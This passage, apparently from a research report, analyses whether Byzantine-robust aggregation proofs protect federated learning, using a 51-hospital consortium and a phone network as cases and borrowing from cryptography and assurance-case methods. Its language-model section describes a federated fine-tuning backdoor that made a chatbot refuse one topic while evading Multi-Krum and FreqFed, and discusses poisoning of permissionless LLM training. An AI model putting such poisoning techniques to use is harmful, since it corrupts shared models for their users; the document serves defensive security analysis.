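Chen, Zhao and colleagues overstate how much random selection helps. They calculate a 0.001% chance that an attack can continue for five rounds in a row, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular client in all five rounds. If ten of the 100 clients are hostile, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

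In a small consortium, random selection can even help the attackers. If the server picked ten of the 51 hospitals each night, about one round in 24 would include at least five of the 12 compromised ones, and the median tolerates at most four in a group of ten. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) therefore derives a condition on how many clients the server has to sample for its guarantee to hold.

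The same 2026 study lists 14 software platforms for federated learning, only three of which offer robust rules such as Krum or Bulyan. For many systems in use, the practical question is how well plain averaging resists attacks.

### Language models and open networks

Much less evidence exists for language models. *FedSecurity* included a billion-parameter model that ten clients trained on biomedical questions, but its attacks were mostly flipped labels and random or reversed updates. A survey, *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), argues that poisoned examples can matter more in fine-tuning because it makes only a small number of updates to an already trained model. This is plausible, but the survey does not measure it.

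*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a more demanding test, in which two of ten clients in federated fine-tuning tried to make a chatbot refuse questions on one topic. Multi-Krum is meant to tolerate two hostile clients out of ten, but the attack got past both it and a newer defence, FreqFed. In one configuration, the model refused 94% of questions on the chosen topic and only 4% on others. The backdoor results from small image networks therefore seem to carry over to at least some language models.

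Training over the open internet removes the assumed limit on the number of attackers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a live run in which anyone could help train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, without registration or approval. The run used a validation system called Gauntlet. By March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (2026) had used Gauntlet for a model with 72 billion parameters. *Agora* (July 2026) aims to let anyone contribute a consumer graphics card.

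Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, so their rates do not apply where one person may join many times. Gauntlet instead pays contributors according to how useful their updates are, which should discourage updates that plainly harm the model. But a backdoored update can also improve the model on ordinary text, so a test of average usefulness could accept it.

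Research on attacks lags behind these systems. In September 2025, *Go With The Flow* (2025) called work on decentralised language-model training with Byzantine participants "non-existent". Two months later, *Hail to the Thief* (2025) presented poisoning attacks and defences for one form of this training, in which participants use reinforcement learning. The paper reported only a few test deployments of such systems.

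### The 51 hospitals and a million phones

Suppose a phone network has a million devices and samples 1,000 of them per round. At the rates given by Shejwalkar and colleagues, an attacker could make 100 phones send any update and 1,000 train on false records. An average round would include one phone with false records, and about one round in ten would include a phone that can send any update.

One hostile phone among 1,000 can move the median by only about 0.001 standard deviations per parameter, compared with 0.39 for the 12 hospitals. Attacks that lower accuracy by shifting the median or trimmed mean therefore don't carry over to the phone network unless the attacker controls far more phones than expected.

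Krum is an exception because it can use a single hostile update as the entire aggregate, even with 1,000 clients. It would be a poor choice for phones even without attackers. In a simulation with 1,000 clients and CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among them, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 46.9% accuracy with Krum and 86.6% with averaging.

| Laboratory result | 51 hospitals, 12 compromised | A million phones, at most 0.1% compromised |
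|---|---|---|
| Small shifts and optimised attacks lower accuracy under robust rules | Carries over, and may be worse because patients differ | Does not carry over, except for Krum |
| One extreme update ruins a plain average | Carries over | Carries over unless the server clips updates |
| Norm clipping is enough to protect accuracy | Not shown for so many attackers | Carries over |
| Backdoors work while accuracy stays normal | Carries over | Carries over in part, as clipping stops some of them |
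| Momentum at the clients weakens attacks | Carries over best if patients are similar | Does not carry over |

Momentum does not work on phones because each phone would take part in only one round in 1,000 on average, so its earlier gradients would be long out of date. Khan and colleagues raise the same objection to defences that need a record of each client's past updates.

The conditions of the classic experiments are fairly realistic for the hospitals: a few dozen clients, all present in every round, with a quarter of them hostile if the consortium's assumption is right. The accuracy losses do not carry over, because they varied too much from one network and data set to another, so the hospitals would have to measure their own. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides free software that runs robust rules against configurable attacks and can simulate clients with different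 data. Such a test should report accuracy for each hospital separately. Only 4% of the defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed did this for their clients.

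## How much weight should a security argument still give to the guarantee?

The hospitals can test their own system, but they still have to decide how much weight to give the proof in their security file. They could leave it out, since attackers have beaten all the classic aggregation rules. They could count it only against broken software and crude attacks. Or they could count it in full wherever they can show that its conditions hold.

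### Should the proof count for nothing?

Leaving the proof out of a security argument has some official support. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that motivated attackers can bypass Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules by adding constraints to the attack's optimisation problem. It considers clipping and differential privacy partial remedies that usually reduce accuracy.

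The same document says that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Its documented cases are a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-classification service. All three kept learning from data that strangers sent them, but none was a federated system.

Some proven guarantees about these rules require no assumptions about the honest data, although NIST is right that attackers can get past the rules. If at most 12 of 51 updates are hostile, at least 14 honest values lie at or below the coordinate-wise median, and at least 14 lie at or above it. Under the same condition, the trimmed mean of Yin and colleagues lies between the average of the 27 lowest honest values and the average of the 27 highest. These limits hold no matter how much the hospitals' patients differ or what the attackers know.

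These limits follow from simple arithmetic, so no experiment can overturn them. They offer only modest protection, since the small shift described by Baruch and colleagues stays within them and can still ruin a model. Even so, a security argument that gave the proofs no weight would wrongly imply that a trimmed mean and a plain average are equally exposed to one hospital that sends an enormous vector.

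### Should it count only against faults and crude attacks?

This is a natural compromise for someone who has read the attack papers, because the aggregation rules did well in early tests against machines with mislabeled training data.

However, the theorems apply equally to accidents and sabotage, so when the variance condition fails, Krum's theorem gives no guarantee against a broken disk either. Any assurance against faults must then come from the simple limits above or from experiments, and in some of Fang and colleagues' experiments, flipped labels did real harm. The hospitals would therefore have to test even crude attacks on their own data.

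Accidents can also exceed the permitted number more easily than attackers can. A faulty software release might reach 30 hospitals overnight.

The compromise is also too strict in the rare cases where the conditions hold, because even a sophisticated attack such as the small shift would then barely change the aggregate.

### Should it count in full where the conditions hold?

If a theorem is correct and its conditions hold, its conclusion is true however clever the attacker is. But the conditions have to hold throughout training, and a trial with trusted members can check them only for the models it produces. Attackers may steer the real training toward different models.

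With the newer error bounds, the server can check each live round. Suppose it uses the trimmed mean, whose proven coefficient is $\kappa = 3.9$ for 12 attackers among 51. The server measures the squared distance of every update from the aggregate $F$, drops the 12 smallest and averages the other 39. Call this average $B^2$. The honest updates' average squared distance from their own mean cannot exceed $B^2$, whichever 12 hospitals are hostile. So if

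$$\lVert F \rVert > \sqrt{\kappa}\,B \approx 1.97\,B$$

then $F$ lies closer to the honest mean than to the origin, and the two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. Twelve attackers can make this test fail by sending distant vectors, but they cannot make it pass when it should not.

Training runs may rarely pass this test. In the runs that El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured, the variance among honest gradients was often at least ten times what the older condition for the median allows. With 12 of 51 clients hostile, that means a spread of at least about 51% of the gradient's length, which is at or beyond the newer test's limit too.

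When the test passes, the hospitals deserve full credit for the theorem's conclusion about the direction of one step, but not yet any credit for the claim that the model diagnoses well. Full credit is therefore the right principle, as long as the hospitals claim only the theorem's conclusion in the security file. For most systems, nearly all the evidence will come from experiments, much as it would under the compromise.

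### What happened to security proofs in cryptography

Cryptographers have had a similar dispute for longer. Many encryption and signature schemes have a "proof of security", which shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) review their long-running criticism of such proofs, including *Another look at "provable security"* (2007). A proof can fail to protect users because it describes the system wrongly, defines the attacker too narrowly, assumes too much or contains a mistake. People can also misread what a correct proof guarantees.

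A security proof can describe the system wrongly, as one did for Bluetooth. In 2009 the cryptographer Lindell proved that Bluetooth's method for pairing two devices was secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann published an attack that worked on all implementations. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and then check that nobody has altered them. Lindell's proof assumed that the check covered both coordinates, but real devices checked only one. An attacker could change the other, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with zero as their secret key. The hospitals would make a similar mistake if they cited Yin and colleagues' proof for a trimmed mean that keeps the values nearest the median.

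TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, went through several rounds of proof and attack. In 2001 Krawczyk proved a central part of it secure, using a model that left out padding, the filler added to messages before encryption. Two years later, other researchers recovered parts of messages by observing how the recipient reacted to incorrect padding. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011) wrote in *Provable Security in the Real World* that the proof is mathematically correct but "can't be applied directly to the protocol as specified" (quoted in Koblitz and Menezes).

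The designers of TLS changed the protocol, and in 2011 a new proof covered the revised version, assuming that a failed decryption does not reveal its cause. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson found the cause by measuring small timing differences. They wrote that their attacks did not contradict the proof, and Fang and colleagues later wrote much the same about the proven rates for the median. SSH, a protocol for remote login, has a similar history. Researchers proved several variants secure, attacks followed, and Paterson and Watson then supplied a new analysis in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*.

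Missing constants have caused trouble in cryptography too. A formula without constants seemed to show that users of one random bit generator could safely extract nine bits per step at a common key size. When Koblitz and Menezes put the best available constants into the full result, it guaranteed security only against attackers whose computing time was below a large negative number, so it covered no possible attacker. The trimmed mean's bound of 175 times the gradient's length is similarly uninformative.

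Koblitz and Menezes want to keep using proofs. They say that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the other kinds and on the assumptions. The hospitals don't need to test whether one enormous vector can take over a trimmed mean, and should test for small, persistent shifts instead. Attackers can also read the proof and decide to concentrate on those shifts.

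Degabriele and colleagues describe how practitioners may take a proof as "an absolute statement of security" and then, when an attack from outside the proof's model succeeds, may lose confidence in all such proofs. A security team that trusted Krum completely in 2017 and dismissed every robust rule in 2020 would have followed this pattern.

Robust aggregation has an advantage over cryptography here, because hospitals can measure how much their updates differ. Nobody can measure whether a mathematical problem is hard, so cryptographers rely on the failure of many experts to solve it. The limit on the number of attackers is harder to support. Koblitz and Menezes criticise a comparable assumption in cryptography, that at most half of a secret key leaks through timing or power use, and ask how anyone could be sure of such a limit in the real world. The hospitals can at least vet their members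 and count their software vendors.

### Recording doubts

Safety engineers have methods for deciding how far to trust a proof. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the absence of doubt. The underlying method, eliminative argumentation, builds on *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein). A team lists the reasons a claim might be false, tries to eliminate them one by one, and values each piece of evidence by the doubts it removes.

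*Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) explains why a mathematical proof may not support a claim about a real system. The model may have the wrong structure, its parameters may not match the system, the theorem may state a different property from the one claimed, or the proof may contain an error. None of the attacks on robust aggregation depended on an error in the defenders' proofs.

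Goodenough and Weinstock give the example of a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 that meet at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the remaining side is 5. The claim is that the real side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. The two known sides are accurate to 0.02 and the angle to one degree, also with 99% confidence. They calculate that the remaining side is then within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66%. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the 66% figure should be closer to 73%, still far below 99%.

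About four fifths of the variance comes from the angle, so measuring the angle better would help far more than checking the theorem again. Likewise, the hospitals would gain more from measuring the spread of their honest updates, which is unknown, than from rechecking the proofs about the trimmed mean, which nobody seriously doubts.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes indefeasibility as a demanding standard for a finished argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, explain it as confidence that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. A team may still accept some doubts, provided it does so consciously and records them. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two faults and have good reasons to expect no more, but a third remains possible. The possibility of a thirteenth compromised hospital is the same kind of doubt.

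According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a team may refute a defeater with evidence. If the defeater is right, the team has to change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. Until someone has investigated the defeater, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. By this standard, "poisoning is controlled" is unsupported as long as the file contains no answer to the published attacks.

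### Discounting the guarantee

The hospitals should first replace their claim with the theorem's actual conclusion. For the trimmed mean with the newer bound, the conclusion is that after enough rounds the server can select a model at which the honest hospitals' average gradient has length at most a certain multiple of $G$, the measure of how much their gradients differ. The theorem does not cover diagnoses, so any claim about them needs separate evidence.

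Each condition of the theorem then becomes a separate claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this for any established theory used in an assurance argument. The argument has to show that the theory's conditions hold for this system, but it does not need to repeat the proof.

| Condition | Evidence the hospitals could give |
|---|---|
| The server runs the same rule as in the proof | A code review that covers trimming and weighting |
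| At most 12 of 51 updates are hostile in any round | Enrolment records, certificate checks and a list of software vendors |
| Honest gradients differ by no more than $G$ | A trial with trusted members and checks during live rounds |
| The server itself is honest | Access logs and an independent audit |

Missing hospitals can weaken the guarantee by raising the share of attackers in a round. If only 31 hospitals report and all 12 compromised ones are among them, the trimmed mean's proven coefficient rises from 3.9 to about 28. The server should therefore wait for missing hospitals or skip the round.

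Small doubts about each of several conditions can add up to considerable doubt about whether they all hold. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a team that is 95% sure of each of four claims should be about 81% sure of all four if the claims are independent. Adding up the four 5% doubts gives 20%, which leaves 80% confidence.

Next, the hospitals should put their own numbers into the bound and compare the result with the untrained model. If each hospital uses all its records in every round, the trimmed mean's bound on the gradient length never falls below about $3.9G$. If $G$ is more than about a quarter of the gradient's length at the start, the untrained model already satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee gives no information about training. With random batches and momentum, the bound never falls below about $12G$, so the same problem arises once $G$ exceeds 8.5% of the starting gradient's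 length.

Suppose the hospitals measured $G$ at 15% of the starting gradient (an invented figure). With full data in every round, the theorem would guarantee that the gradient falls to about 59% of its original length. With random batches, it would allow the gradient to be 1.8 times its original length. The consortium would then have to leave the theorem out of its argument, even though all the theorem's conditions hold.

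A security claim based on the guarantee must exclude backdoors, because no convergence theorem covers them. "Poisoning" normally includes backdoors, so the security argument should avoid the word or define it explicitly as attacks on general accuracy.

The published attacks go into the file as defeaters, each with an answer. For a trimmed mean, the list could begin like this:

| Doubt | Answer | Outcome |
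|---|---|---|
| One hospital sends an enormous vector and takes over the model | The rule discards the 12 highest and 12 lowest values | Refuted |
| Twelve hospitals shift every parameter a little in every round | The proof permits this, so only tests can show how much harm it does | Sustained; the claim now rests on tests |
| Attackers optimise their updates for the trimmed mean | Tests by attackers who know the rule | Sustained; the claim now rests on tests |
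| Twelve hospitals plant a backdoor | The proof offers no answer | Sustained; the claim excludes backdoors |
| A shared vendor exposes a thirteenth hospital | A limit on hospitals per vendor makes this less likely | Residual risk |
| The rule discards honest values from a hospital with unusual patients | The hospitals monitor accuracy at each site | Residual risk |

Gohar and colleagues recommend recording the reasoning behind each defeater, the assumptions it depends on and how serious it would be. This record matters most when a team dismisses a defeater, because reviewers need to check why. For instance, if the hospitals dismissed the small shift because their patients were similar, they should reconsider it when a new member with different patients joins.

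Finally, the hospitals need tests by adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attacks against it. NIST cites a study in which Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences this way, and notes their advice not to rely on well-known attacks alone. Those defences protected trained models against manipulated inputs, so their result is not evidence about aggregation rules, but the advice applies to both.

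People who did not choose the rule should run the tests. They should control 12 hospitals, see every honest update and be free to change tactics between rounds. They should score the model that the hospitals would deploy, not the best one from any round. The hospitals also have to decide in advance how much damage they would accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that the method leaves such thresholds to its users.

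### How much does the proof add?

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the general point that a risk assessment gives the probability of harm only on the condition that its main argument is correct. For a proof with conditions, the law of total probability separates the two cases:

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(\text{hold})\,P(\text{safe} \mid \text{hold}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(\text{safe} \mid \text{fail})$$

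Here "hold" means all the theorem's conditions are met throughout training, and "fail" means at least one is not. Suppose "safe" means an attack by 12 hospitals lowers the model's accuracy by no more than three percentage points. The probabilities that follow are invented. If the conditions hold, the chance of a safe result is 99%, which is generous because the theorem is not about accuracy. If they fail, experiments suggest a chance of 70%.

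| Chance that the conditions hold | Chance of a safe result | Amount added by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.6% | 27.6 points |
| 50% | 84.5% | 14.5 points |
| 5% | 71.5% | 1.5 points |
| 1% | 70.3% | 0.3 points |

In the last row, a flawless theorem that raised 99% to 100% would improve the result by only 0.01 percentage points, while better defences and tests that raised 70% to 80% would improve it by 9.9 points. The classic theorems probably belong in this row, because training almost never met Krum's condition when El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured it.

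Bloomfield and Rushby use the same formula to show how partial trust in an argument can reduce the testing a system needs. They say early regulators of nuclear protection systems seemed to presume that a system was faulty and required tests to show that it would fail less than once in a thousand demands. If the regulators had been 90% confident that the system had no faults, tests showing less than one failure in a hundred demands would have given the same overall assurance. With 1% confidence, the tests would have had to be practically as strict as with no confidence at all.

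That calculation assumes the demands arrive at random, but an attacker looks for the one that does the most damage. The 70% in the example is therefore an estimate for the attacks the testers could think of, and it may fall when someone publishes a stronger attack.

The formula is more useful for finding the weak part of an argument than for producing a number to report. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence in an assurance argument would give trustworthy results in practice.

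### Several robust rules in a row

A consortium might try to make up for weak guarantees by applying several rules in sequence, such as clipping, then Multi-Krum, then a trimmed mean. If each rule independently missed 10% of attacks, all three would miss only one attack in a thousand.

But the rules do not fail independently. They all depend on honest updates resembling one another, so a wide honest spread weakens them all at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the spread is wide in 10% of training runs. Each rule misses 82% of attacks in those runs and 2% in the others, which still averages 10%. The chance that all three miss is then

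$$0.1 \times 0.82^3 + 0.9 \times 0.02^3 \approx 5.5\%$$

This is 55 times the figure for independent rules. An attacker who designs one update to get past all three could push it as high as 10%, and the extra rules would then add no protection. A single small shift did get past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from computer systems. An engineer may argue separately that tasks cannot take each other's processor time and that they cannot use each other's memory. But the same operating system may enforce both restrictions, so one fault could defeat both claims at once.

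One rule can even weaken another, as Bulyan's selection step did in the tests by Baruch and colleagues. Something similar could happen if the hospitals used Multi-Krum to select 39 updates and then applied a trimmed mean. All 12 hostile updates might be selected, leaving the trimmed mean with 12 attackers among 39 clients instead of among 51. Its proven coefficient would then rise from 3.9 to 8.6. The bound would also refer to the average of only the 27 honest hospitals selected.

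A second defence is more valuable if it uses different information from the first. Fenaux and colleagues found that retraining the model on clean data stopped some backdoors that Krum had let through. Retraining would fail if the clean data were bad, but unlike Krum, it does not depend on honest updates being alike. The hospitals should test the two defences together against an attack designed to defeat both.

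### The hospitals' argument, rewritten

The original argument had three steps:

1. The aggregation rule is proved robust.
2. Attackers have compromised at most 12 of the 51 hospitals.
3. Therefore, poisoning is controlled.

Suppose the consortium now uses the trimmed mean, trains with random batches and measures $G$ at 15% of the starting gradient, as in the earlier example. The convergence theorem then contributes nothing. The new argument, with invented test results, could read:

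1. In every round, at most 12 of the 51 hospitals send hostile updates. The evidence is the consortium's enrolment and certificate checks, and a rule that no software vendor may serve more than 12 members.
2. The server waits for all 51 updates, weights them equally, and drops the 12 highest and 12 lowest values for each parameter before averaging. A code review and the server's logs support this.
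3. If claims 1 and 2 are true, every aggregated value lies between the average of the 27 lowest honest values and the average of the 27 highest. This is proved, and it requires nothing of the hospitals' data.
4. In tests on the hospitals' own data, adaptive attackers with control of 12 hospitals and full knowledge of the honest updates lowered overall accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and accuracy at any single hospital by at most 9.
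5. The argument does not cover backdoors, or attacks stronger than those in the tests.

Claim 1 is still the weakest. Limiting each vendor to 12 hospitals prevents one break-in from exceeding the permitted number, but two break-ins could exceed it, so the consortium has to record this as a residual risk.

Under the new argument, the hospitals can keep training together even though some members may be compromised, provided they can accept losses of the size found in the tests. They can also tell a regulator that no single hospital can replace the shared model in one round, which would be false under plain averaging. The argument does not justify admitting unvetted members, relaxing the limit on vendors, or using the model without a doctor's review for patients with rare conditions, for whom a backdoor would be hardest to notice.

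If someone publishes a stronger attack on the trimmed mean, the hospitals have to repeat the tests behind claim 4, but claim 3 still holds. If two of their software vendors merge and together serve more than 12 members, claim 1 is no longer supported, and the consortium cannot rely on claims 3 and 4 until it changes suppliers or plans for more attackers.
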